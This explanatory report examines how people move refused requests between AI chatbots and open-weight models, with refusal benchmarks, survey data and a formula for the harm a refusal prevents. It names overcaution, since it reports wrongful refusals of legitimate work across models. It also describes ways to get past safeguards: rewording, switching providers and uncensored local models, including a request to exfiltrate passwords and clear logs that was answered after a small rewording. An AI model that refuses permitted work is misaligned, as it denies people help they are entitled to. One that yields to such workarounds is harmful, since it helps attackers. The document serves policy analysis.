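# How users route tasks across AI models with different safety policies, and what one provider's refusals then prevent

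## What a refusal is and why models refuse different things

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, answer most of what people ask them. A refusal happens when the model, or the company that runs it, declines a request because of a safety policy, such as a rule against answering questions about explosives. Getting a long calculation wrong is not a refusal, because the cause is the model's limited skill rather than a rule its developer chose. Some refusals are wrongful, meaning that they block legitimate requests the policy was not meant to stop, such as a toxicologist's question about a poison.

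Refusals are rare in everyday use. *HealMed* (2026), a test of AI models on medicine, put 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages to four commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate, at 0.44%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Refusals are concentrated in a few subjects, including weapons, crime, hacking, sex and politics, where developers disagree about what to allow. One company's model will often answer a request that another's refuses.

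### The layers that can stop a request

Models learn the familiar refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", in training. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then to follow instructions, and finally rewards it for the behaviour the company wants, including turning down harmful requests. The learned behaviour is stored in the model's weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Training makes these refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

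Companies that run their own models therefore put more safeguards around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this defence-in-depth, which means using several independent layers so that others still hold when one fails. Filters are the next layer. An input filter is a separate program that reads the request and decides whether to pass it to the model. It does not check what the model then writes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) points out that the answer to a harmless-looking request can turn into operational detail halfway through. Its output filter estimates the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) is unsafe as the model produces it, and the service can cut the answer off midway.

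Besides filtering requests, a company that runs a model can check who its customers are, look for misuse across many conversations and ban people. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes Anthropic, the developer of Claude, screening queries for hacking and biological-weapons risks and shutting down accounts. Unlike a filter, which stops a single request, a ban stops a person from making any more, at least until they open another account or switch to another provider.

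Nearly all of these safeguards disappear when someone runs a model on their own machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what is lost. A developer can publish filters alongside a model, but users can turn them off. No company sees the conversations, and there is no account to close. The model's trained refusals remain because they are part of its weights, though further training can undo them. Gaps in the model's knowledge also remain. Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. The results are mixed, since filtering has sharply reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, but one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

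The company also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

### Hosted, open-weight and uncensored models

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and people use it through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run privately and alter. "Open source" is a stricter label. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, it should also cover enough information and code for outsiders to study the system, whereas an open-weight release can leave the model's data and history obscure.

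A model can be both hosted and open-weight. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them by subscription and API. Any filters and monitoring Moonshot applies to the hosted version are absent from a downloaded copy, which has only the restrictions it learned in training. Most organisations that choose the download do so for reasons other than avoiding refusals. The ADL, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, lists cost, flexibility, privacy and control over company data as reasons.

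An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it rarely or never refuses. The people who make these models usually share them, so users don't have to alter one themselves. Casper and colleagues report that thousands have been shared. "Permissive model" is a broader term for any model, hosted or local, that answers a request another model refuses.

Routing, the choice of which model gets which task, can be done by a person or by software. A person might use one chatbot for code, another for letters, and a local model for confidential papers. Software can also send the same question to several models and merge their answers, as Fusion does. Fusion is a product of OpenRouter, a company that offers many developers' models through a single connection. According to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, a panel of three cheaper models from three companies came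 within a percentage point of Anthropic's Fable 5 at about half the cost. But each company has its own refusal policy, and a user who reads only the merged answer may never learn that one of the models declined.

### How far models differ

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design in May 2026, five times each. The requests came in sets of three, with the same task aimed at different targets. In one set the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor, then to a protein of the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin that US law controls. The authors call these levels benign, borderline and dual-use, and even the dual-use requests kept a setting of legitimate research. A separate group of 15 requests had no such setting and asked outright for something harmful. The rates for nine of the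 models show the spread:

| Model (developer) | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
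| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The column for openly harmful requests matters most for misuse. Seven of the 19 models refused every time, while DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused once in 75 tries. Even where the strict developers agreed completely, other models were willing. (Willing is all this shows. A refusal count does not grade how useful the answer would have been to someone trying to do harm.)

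The benign column shows wrongful refusals, and the strict models differ widely on it. Grok 4.20 refused all the openly harmful requests and 3% of the benign ones, while Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything. Versions from the same company also differ. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the benign requests, less than half its successor's rate, although both refused every dual-use request. Rates like these can go out of date with the next release.

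Weidener and colleagues then found that refusals depended on which company made the model. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest, though the uncertainty range is wide, roughly 6 to 78, because the calculation included so few models. They found no effect of the developer's country, but they tested only one European model and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% were classified as safety policy, which the researchers take as a sign of a filter with a few stock replies. They tested the services as customers get them, including filters, so the results don't show how strict the model weights alone would be.

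Models rank differently by how often they refuse political requests. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders. The Board, which rules on Meta's content decisions, had the cloud hosts' safety filters switched off, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter, regardless of the country. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests about countries that punish such criticism and none about countries that tolerate it.

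A model that is permissive about one subject is seldom permissive about everything. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that the strictest model, a small Llama, complied with 8% of requests, while the most willing, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, complied with 38%. Nearly all the models agreed on some subjects. They declined 95% of requests about violent crime and 92% of those about sex-related crime, but only 47% of those for specialised advice. People with requests about either kind of crime therefore have fewer models to turn to.

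### Why developers draw the line in different places

Law is the most obvious reason models refuse different things, and in China legal compliance includes political censorship. Chinese rules require AI services to "uphold the core socialist values", and the authorities reportedly ordered two sites to cease operations in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions, in three language versions, to five Chinese chat services for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They found that services could block the user's request, the web search that followed or the answer. Sometimes a nearly complete answer had already reached the user's computer when the service replaced it with an error message. All of this blocking happens outside the model, so it isn't included when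 a company publishes the model's weights.

A country's restrictions on speech can also show up in models' responses to users elsewhere. The Oversight Board's researchers sent their requests from Australia, and the ten models refused 34% of those about repressive countries, compared with 14% of those about other countries. Some refusals by Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. The Board could not determine whether the cause was training data, deliberate restriction or something else, and it warns against trusting the reasons that models give. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five requested flyers against Donald Trump but refused all five against Xi Jinping, in one case on the ground that it made no such material about any political leader.

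Companies have commercial reasons both to avoid refusals and to make them. Wrongful refusals drive customers away. Weidener and colleagues note that one refusal stops the whole run in an automated research pipeline, and developers now advertise how seldom their models refuse by mistake. Embarrassing answers can also hurt a company. The Oversight Board thinks it likely that Anthropic and Google tuned some models to avoid political opinions that might invite charges of bias. By contrast, xAI says it wants to "maximize" user control, and Grok 4 Fast almost never declined to give an opinion. Companies with the strongest hosted models also have more cause to be strict because, according to Casper and colleagues, they have reported that these models are approaching critical risk thresholds. That would be consistent with the results in *RefusalBench*, where GPT-5.5 refused three times as often as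 GPT-5.4 Mini.

Finally, developers hold different views about what does harm. Anthropic's models refused every borderline request to design or engineer a protein but only 35% of requests to write analysis scripts about the same class of organisms, which suggests that Anthropic considers making things more dangerous than studying data. Models also differ on whether to help people break unjust rules. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* describes tests of such requests, in cases from petty church discipline to state persecution. Most models overwhelmingly refused. Grok helped far more often, but was bad at telling legitimate requests from illegitimate ones.

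### What a refused user can do

A refusal ends one exchange, and the person who receives it has several ways to go on:

- Give up. Whatever the request would have led to, good or bad, does not happen by this route.
- Reword the request and try the same model again. An honest user may only need to supply missing context. Persistence can also pay for others: the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they get ten attempts. But the provider can watch those attempts and close the account.
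- Ask another hosted model. This takes a minute. The second company has its own filters and monitoring, but normally no record that the first one refused.
- Use a local model, uncensored or not. Nobody is watching, though the user needs suitable hardware and may have to accept a weaker model.
- Use a search engine, or ask a person who knows. Both were available before language models, and they limit how much any refusal can withhold.

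A provider can count its refusals, but it can't tell from the count which of these things people did next. A chemist who gets an answer from a second chatbot has lost only a few minutes, and so has a would-be poisoner, in which case the first company's policy has prevented very little. If the second chatbot gives worse help, or the poisoner never tries it, the policy has prevented more. How much harm one provider's refusals prevent when others will answer therefore depends on how many refused people move on and how good a substitute they find, both of which researchers can try to measure.

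## How to calculate what one provider's refusal prevents

The harm a refusal prevents is the harm that would follow if the provider answered, minus the harm that follows if it refuses and people then do something else. The formula below for calculating this was developed for this report and does not come from a published study. It is only arithmetic, and good figures exist for few of its terms, but it shows which figures matter and when.

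### The formula

Let *h* be the harm that would follow if one provider answered the harmful requests it refuses, counting only harm that the answers add. If a person could do the same damage with a search engine, *h* is zero for that request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to hacking requests. It rates how much of an attack the model's answer would carry out, how much damage the attack could do and how much expertise the answer supplies. But it compares the attacker with someone who has no model, rather than with someone who will try another one. Ratings like these can help to estimate *h*, and the effect of switching models needs separate terms.

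After the refusals, the requests divide into shares that add up to one:

- Users give up on a share *g*, and none of that harm happens.
- The same provider answers a share *b* after all, because users reword the request or split it into harmless-looking parts. All of that harm happens.
- Users take a share *s* to another model. How much harm follows depends on *q*, the relative usefulness of the second model: the harm it makes possible, as a fraction of what the refusing model would have made possible.

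Rewording a refused request can be enough to get an answer from the same provider. Linder and colleagues describe two requests to copy files of passwords from a company's cloud storage and then clear the activity logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

The harm that still happens after a refusal is *bh* from the people who get round it plus *sqh* from the people who switch. Subtracting both from *h* leaves:

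**harm prevented = *h*(1 − *b* − *sq*)**

Since the shares add up to one, this is the same as *h* multiplied by *g* + *s*(1 − *q*). In words, a refusal prevents all the harm of the people who give up, plus whatever the switchers lose by using a worse model. (If the second model is better for the purpose than the first, *q* is above 1, and a refusal can increase the harm.)

### Three invented cases

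The numbers in this table are made up to show how much the result can vary.

| Invented case | Give up (*g*) | Same provider answers (*b*) | Switch (*s*) | Relative usefulness (*q*) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitute | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 9.5% of *h* |
| Leaky refusal | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% of *h* |
| Weak substitute | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 83% of *h* |

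When there is a good substitute, the switching rate and the relative usefulness matter most, and they matter equally because the formula multiplies them. Halving either one raises the share of harm the refusal prevents from 9.5% to 52%, assuming that people who no longer switch give up. The provider controls neither, though it could make its refusals harder to get round. But if the 5% who used to succeed then switched to the substitute, the share of harm prevented would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point.

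In the leaky case, *b* matters most. Rewording and switching each let through a fifth of the harm, but rewording does so with far fewer people because everyone who succeeds at it gets the full-strength answer. If the provider stopped rewording from working, and those people then gave up or switched in the same proportions as everyone else, the refusal would prevent 75% of the harm. Halving the usefulness of the substitute instead would bring the figure to only 70%. This is also the only case in which the provider can make most of the improvement on its own.

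The result in the weak-substitute case depends on *q*. Even if everyone who gave up had switched instead, the refusal would still prevent 76% of the harm, because switching gets people so little. If *q* rises to 0.95 and nothing else changes, the share of harm prevented drops from 83% to 38%. A rival's new release could cause that drop in a day, even if the refusing provider changed nothing.

Records of real misuse help estimate *s*, and comparisons of what different models can do help estimate *q*. Both vary by subject, so a provider could be in the good-substitute position for scam emails and the weak-substitute position for something only the best models can do.

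### Counting harm instead of people

Users differ too, so an average over users can mislead badly. In another invented example, 99 of 100 harmful requests come from casual users who behave as in the weak-substitute case, so a refusal prevents 83% of their harm. The other comes from a skilled attacker who behaves as in the good-substitute case and would do a thousand times as much damage as any of the others. The share of harm prevented averages 82% across the requests, but the refusals prevent only 16% of the total harm.

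The thousandfold gap is arbitrary, but some gap of this kind is likely. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, and that the people behind those attacks can often find or build their own tools. The shares in the formula should therefore be shares of harm, which a provider can't measure by counting how many refused users gave up.

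*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates the same two kinds of people in a model of whether a developer should publish an AI model's weights. Sophisticated attackers look for a substitute when they can't get the original. They can steal weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get. For each group, the capability a release adds is the released model's usefulness multiplied by the chance that the group doesn't already have an adequate substitute.

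Commey's formula is the closest published one to the formula above. The two agree if nobody gets around the refusal and every substitute is as good as the original (*b* = 0 and *q* = 1). The harm prevented is then *h*(1 − *s*), which is usefulness multiplied by the chance of having no substitute. Commey's formula handles quality more crudely, since it counts a substitute as either adequate or not, but it is better on time, which the formula above leaves out. It assumes that substitutes appear at some average rate, so the chance of still lacking one falls over time. At the rate Commey picks for sophisticated attackers, 0.95 a year, that chance is 39% after one year and 15% after two. For opportunistic attackers the rate may be close to zero, in which case withholding the model keeps nearly all its effect on them.

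Commey states that these rates are illustrative. Six of the model's inputs remain unmeasured, including how long sophisticated actors take to find a substitute and how much harm would come from attackers who could act only with an easy public release.

### Answering and watching instead of refusing

The company behind a hosted model can answer a harmful request, keep watching the account and step in later. The calculation so far leaves out this possibility. Suppose the company catches a share *d* of harmful users and stops them completely, before they do any damage. Answering then leads to harm of *h*(1 − *d*).

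The same monitoring covers people who get round a refusal, because they are still on the provider's service. It doesn't cover people who have left. The value of refusing becomes:

***h*[(1 − *d*)(1 − *b*) − *sq*]**

With *d* = 0.3 in the good-substitute case, 0.70*h* of harm follows if the provider answers. If it refuses, the people who get round the refusal cause 0.035*h* and the switchers cause 0.855*h*, for a total of 0.89*h*. Refusing therefore adds 0.19*h* of harm, because it sends nine in ten users away from the only company that would have stopped some of them.

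In a variant with one assumption changed, the provider still catches 30% of harmful users but can only ban them. As with refused users, 90% of banned users take their request to the other model and the rest give up. Answering now leads to 0.957*h* of harm and refusing leads to 0.903*h*, so the refusal prevents about 0.05*h* of harm.

The sign flips depending on what happens to people after the provider catches them. If being caught stops them from causing harm, a refusal gives up a chance to prevent that harm. If they are only banned, the ban sends them to another model, much as a refusal would have done earlier, so the provider loses little by refusing at the start.

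Which assumption is more accurate depends on the crime. A ban can interrupt a project that needs weeks of help, particularly if the provider also tells the police. If someone needed only one answer and already has it, a ban comes too late and *d* is effectively zero.

The negative result also depends on users having a good substitute. If catching harmful users does stop them, refusing is worse than answering once the provider catches more than 10% of them in the good-substitute case. That threshold rises to 75% in the leaky case and 87% in the weak-substitute case, where the provider would need extraordinarily good monitoring for answering to be safer.

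The value of the refusal also depends on where the switchers go. The figure of −0.19*h* assumes that nobody watches them there, which is true if they run a model on their own computer. If they go to another hosted model whose owner also catches and stops 30%, the value rises to about +0.07*h*.

Commey's model includes monitoring more roughly. It assumes that opportunistic misuse of a controlled, hosted model would be 4% of what an unrestricted release would bring. This figure doesn't separate the misuse that refusals prevent from the misuse that monitoring prevents.

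### The cost of wrongful refusals

A rule that stops harmful requests will stop some legitimate ones, and their cost belongs in the calculation. Let *c* be the benefit that a legitimate user would have got from the answer, and *n* the number of wrongful refusals for each harmful request that the rule blocks. (Here *h* is the harm from one such request.) Refused legitimate users also give up, reword or switch, so the cost has the same form as the benefit, with their own shares marked by a dash:

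**net value = *h*(1 − *b* − *sq*) − *nc*(1 − *b′* − *s′q′*)**

If legitimate users behaved exactly like harmful ones, the two brackets would be equal. Switching would then shrink the benefit and the cost of the rule by the same factor. A rule worth having would still be worth having, only by less, and the test would be whether *h* exceeds *nc*. (This ignores the time that people lose in switching, which a wrongful refusal costs even when a perfect substitute is a click away.)

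Legitimate users may well respond to a refusal differently from harmful ones. Suppose half of the legitimate users give up because their employer allows only one model, 20% get their answer by adding context, and 30% switch to a model with a relative usefulness of 0.95. A wrongful refusal then destroys 51.5% of the benefit, while a correct one in the good-substitute case prevents 9.5% of the harm. With one wrongful refusal for every harmful request blocked, the harm from a harmful request would have to be more than 5.4 times the benefit of a legitimate one for the rule to do more good than harm. With ten wrongful refusals, it would have to be more than 54 times.

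Commey worries about the same imbalance. In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, at a rate of 0.95 a year against 0.70, so withholding an AI model delays defenders more. The order can also be reversed. In a case where defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, Commey calculates that releasing the model adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders over a year.

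The size of *n* also depends on the provider. Weidener and colleagues found that models that block the same harmful requests can differ widely in how many benign ones they refuse. Linder and colleagues want developers to consider how often legitimate users make a given request, as well as how much it helps defenders, because small benefits to many people add up. They leave each organisation to set its own threshold, based on its tolerance for risk.

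### When harm stops only if everyone refuses

The formula holds the other providers' policies fixed. Those policies partly determine *s* and *q*, which leads to an awkward result when several providers are equally good.

Suppose three providers, A, B and C, offer interchangeable models, and every refused user will try all of them. Harm is then prevented only if all three refuse. If A refuses first, its users go to B and C, so A's refusal prevents nothing. If B refuses next, all the users go to C, so B's refusal prevents nothing either. If C then refuses, its refusal prevents all of the harm, even though C did the same thing as A and B.

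The three providers could start refusing in six different orders, and each provider comes last in two of them. On average across these orders, each provider's refusal prevents one third of the harm. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, a standard way to share credit for something several parties achieved together.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, runs into the same difficulty in a model of three companies racing to build very advanced AI. Two forces push the companies to go faster than they would under a common rule: the commercial prize for getting ahead, and each company bearing only part of the danger its own speed creates. Removing the prize eliminates about 91% of the extra risk of catastrophe if it is removed first, but only about 39% if the other force is removed before it. Gan reports both figures and their average, about 65%.

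An average of this kind doesn't predict what will happen if one provider drops its refusal. That depends on what the other providers are doing now. If B or C already answers, A can start answering without causing additional harm. If B and C both refuse, A's refusal prevents all of the harm. But all three could drop their refusals at once, each reasoning that users can already go to the other two, and so allow a lot of harm that their refusals together had prevented.

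An open-weight model changes the example more than another company would, because no one can make it refuse once people have downloaded it. Let C be such a model, one that will answer anything. If C is as useful as A and B, their refusals prevent nothing even if they coordinate, because neither can be the last to refuse. But if C has a relative usefulness of 0.4, A and B together prevent 60% of the harm by refusing, or 30% each on average. The gap in usefulness between hosted and open-weight models therefore limits how much harm all the hosted providers can prevent together.

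A provider's commercial interests can instead favor looser rules. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios based on game theory, includes one in which two AI companies negotiate a joint standard against abuse. If one company is strict and its rival quietly loosens its rules, most of the harmful users move to the rival. The strict company loses business and the world is hardly safer. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would be better off if both stayed strict, but each gains by loosening its rules whatever the other does. The scenario is invented, so it illustrates the incentive but doesn't measure how strong it is in practice.

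### What economic models include and leave out

Companies may spend too little on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many of the harms fall on third parties, and that a company that invests heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to one that moves faster. The January 2025 edition noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, but also said that fear of losing users' trust might push companies to invest more. Economists have since built several formal models of safety investment. Most of them cover companies along one supply chain, and they rarely include refused users who go to another provider.

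*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over its fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and more safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

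In this model, competition between the firms improves safety. Each firm generally invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because having fewer accidents gives it an edge over its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because its training benefits every firm but bargaining leaves it with only part of the value of that benefit. A legal minimum raises safety, although a very strict one can make the technology unprofitable and drive the provider out of the market.

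Tsoy names competing providers and open-weight models as subjects for future work and sketches both in an appendix. In the sketch, a second provider changes only what a firm could get by walking away from the first, so fees fall and safety investment stays the same. This depends on switching being costly for firms, because otherwise the providers would undercut each other until none made a profit. An open-weight model has a similar effect on the bargaining, but a firm that actually used one would generally end up with less safety training in total, since no provider would add to it.

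Tsoy's sketch does not show that competition leaves refusals intact. The customers in the model pay for accidents, so they want a safer AI and will pay more for it, whereas a person who wants help with a crime wants a less safe one. Tsoy counts refusing to assist with misconduct among the things that safety training can improve, but no one in the model responds to a refusal by going to a competitor. The model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also has no point at which more safety training makes the AI less useful, so it doesn't weigh a growing loss from wrongful refusals against the gain.

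*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also looks at a single supply chain. One company develops a general-purpose model, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

Their main result is that a weak rule for the specialist alone can make the product less safe. In their simplest example, the two companies reach a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer knows that the specialist must meet this minimum whatever happens, so it cuts its own spending and safety falls to 0.49. Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist instead raise safety to 1 and leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. The model has no rival developer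 or open-weight substitute, so it can't show what happens when users leave a product that has become stricter.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that chooses how open to make its model, from fully closed to fully open, and a specialist that then adapts it. The better the model performs, the more the developer tends to prefer to keep it closed, because it can earn enough from subscriptions and licences without help. That would fit a market in which the best models are closed and the open ones trail by some months, the gap that keeps *q* below 1. But the companies' payoffs contain no term for misuse, and managing the safety risks of an open model appears only as part of the cost of releasing it.

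Models of the race to build advanced AI include competing developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to the maximum. When the danger is low enough, racing at maximum speed is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the kind the paper considers keeps both firms permanently below that speed. In Gan's model of three companies, one company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. The company's rivals may slow down too or speed up in response, depending on how large the prize is compared with what they would lose in a catastrophe.

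The refusal formula doesn't account for how competitors respond. If one provider becomes stricter, its competitors might copy it, or they might relax their own rules to attract the customers it turns away. Either response would change *s* and *q*. Gan's results don't show which is more likely, because the companies in that model choose how fast to do research and customers play no part in the contest.

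Gan also concludes that if every company published its research findings at once, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of a common rule. This seems to contradict the example of A, B and C because the two results concern different dangers. Gan's catastrophe comes from AI systems that escape their developers' control, and openness helps by removing the reason to race. With misuse, the danger comes from users, and a published model gives those who have been refused an alternative.

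## How many people use several models, and why they choose them

Someone who already has a second chatbot can take a refused request there in seconds. Surveys of how many people use several models show how many have this option, but they can't establish *s*, the switching rate, because people keep a second chatbot for many reasons besides refusals.

### How many people use more than one

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI chat users in late 2025 and found that 82.4% had used two or more models in the previous six months. Respondents had used 2.83 models on average, and more than half had used at least three.

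The respondents were unusually keen users. The researchers recruited them through technology forums, mainly on Reddit, and through professional networks. The survey received 388 responses, but the 82.4% comes from the 170 people who gave complete answers. About 80% of the respondents who described themselves used AI daily, and half were software developers or students. Daily use was much more common among people who finished the questionnaire (81%) than among those who dropped out partway (29%).

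The questionnaire changed midway too. The first 151 people saw a list of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok) and could write in others. Enough of them wrote in DeepSeek or Mistral that the researchers added both to the list for the next 237 people. The comparisons between models come from those 237 people's answers. A longer list tends to raise the number of models people report, because a tick box reminds them of models they might not have written in. The researchers compared early respondents with late ones to see whether the change had an effect, but those two groups add up to 237, so apparently both saw the longer list and the comparison can't show what the change did.

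Surveys of the general public give lower figures. Pollsters usually publish the share of adults who use each chatbot, not how many each person uses. Adding up those shares and dividing by the share who use any chatbot gives the average per user. Ipsos (2026), polling for the research group Epoch AI, asked 2,021 US adults in March 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week. The shares add up to 85%, and half of adults had used at least one service, so the average user had used 1.7 services.

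Two other surveys give somewhat higher averages. The results of a May 2026 Edison Research poll, reported in PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026), work out at 2.0 chatbots per weekly user. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the broader question of which chatbots people "ever use", which gives an average of about 2.4.

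| Survey | When | Who answered | Period covered | Models or services per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awan and colleagues | Late 2025 | 170 AI users, recruited online | Past six months | 2.83 |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Ever use | about 2.4 |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | 2,021 US adults | Past week | about 1.7 |
| Edison Research, in PPC Land | May 2026 | 1,030 US adults | Past week | about 2.0 |

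An average of two chatbots per user doesn't show how many people use more than one. Everyone could use two, or a sixth of users could use seven and the rest one. The Edison figures give a minimum for that number. In the week of the poll, 43% of adults used ChatGPT and 38% used Gemini. Those shares add up to 81%, but only 65% used any chatbot, so at least 16% of adults, or about a quarter of weekly users, must have used both. The Pew data can't narrow this down because Pew asked each person about ChatGPT and only three of the six other brands.

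The true share is probably well below four in five, because many AI users have little occasion to use a second chatbot. In the Ipsos survey, a third of AI users had used AI on only one day that week, and most had done no more than one or two quick tasks on their busiest day.

Some people also count as users of a second service they didn't choose. Among the Gemini users Ipsos questioned, 47% had seen an AI summary above their Google search results, and 39% had typed a question into Gemini's own site or app. A ChatGPT user who reads those summaries counts as using both services, but may never have considered asking Gemini a question.

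Measured visits suggest even less overlap. According to Comscore's *AI Assistants Go Mobile* (2025), over 85% of users of the top AI assistants stick to one platform. Comscore, an audience-measurement company, tracks visits on computers and phones instead of relying on people's memory. Its figures date from the first half of 2025, when fewer people used AI, but timing alone can't explain the gap between its result and the 82.4%. Much of the gap probably comes from the Reddit sample and the six-month window, which also includes models that people tried for a while and dropped.

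There is less evidence about organisations. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, in which most organisations were running several models at once, though individual employees may not be able to choose among them. In an Ipsos survey of 373 people who used AI for work, half had used their own account or a free service, 33% had used one that their employer provided, and 11% had used both. An employer that allows only one model therefore has limited control over where its staff take a refused request, at least when the work isn't confidential.

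None of these surveys lists "a model on my own computer" as an answer. In the Ipsos survey, 2% of adults chose "Other", which could include local models, though someone who runs one at home may not think of it as an AI service. Download counts like the one for gpt-oss-120b don't show how many people run local models, because one company's servers can download the same model repeatedly and a hobbyist may download it without ever running it.

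### The reasons people give

Awan and colleagues asked the users of each model to rate nine possible reasons for choosing it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Grok users rated content policy highest, with an average of 3.69. It was not the top reason for users of ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

Only 26 people rated Grok, so the uncertainty is about half a point either way. Content policy was their top reason for using it, but it scored lower than ChatGPT's interface did among ChatGPT users (4.06) or word of mouth did among DeepSeek users (4.02). The question asked about "censorship/content policy alignment", which someone could rate highly because they like Grok's politics, even if no other model had ever refused them. All but one of the 26 had used another AI chatbot before Grok. This is consistent with people going there after finding other models too strict, but it would also be expected for any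 chatbot that entered the market late.

The survey also had an open question about the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models. Of the 170 answers, 26 (15.3%) were about censorship, including needless refusals and blocked creative writing. Only made-up facts drew more complaints, at 22.4%. The censorship complaints were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers sorted the answers themselves, did not check whether independent coders would agree, and treat the counts as rough. The censorship share is strikingly high for a problem so rare in ordinary use. Heavy users send many more requests, though, and one refusal in the middle of a project may be more memorable than hundreds of answers.

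The researchers did not ask those 26 people whether they had gone elsewhere. Among the 45 people who rated Claude, those who used more models tended to be less satisfied with it (a rank correlation of −0.39), which suggests that some were looking for something better. If refusals were the reason, the same pattern should appear among ChatGPT users, since ChatGPT also drew many of the censorship complaints. But the correlation for ChatGPT was only −0.15, which could easily be chance.

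Other reasons for keeping a second chatbot apply to far more people. In the Ipsos survey, 34% of AI users said that at least once or twice a month they had to wait before they could send more messages. An obvious way to avoid the wait is to open another chatbot, and most have a free version. *From Trait to Behavior* (2026) explains people's intention to use several AI platforms by their desire for novelty and their belief that the platforms have complementary strengths, and does not include refusals as a factor.

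It is also unclear how neatly people divide their tasks between chatbots. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) reports that 60% turn to ChatGPT for shopping and 57% to Gemini, with a similarly small gap for entertainment and hobbies. It describes consumers as "switching by task", but these figures fit people who use the two interchangeably at least as well. Interchangeable use matters more for refusals, because someone who already asks both chatbots the same sort of question has little to learn before taking a refused one to the other.

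### What people send to open-weight models

Traffic records don't depend on what people remember or admit. The largest published set comes from OpenRouter, the company behind Fusion. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025.

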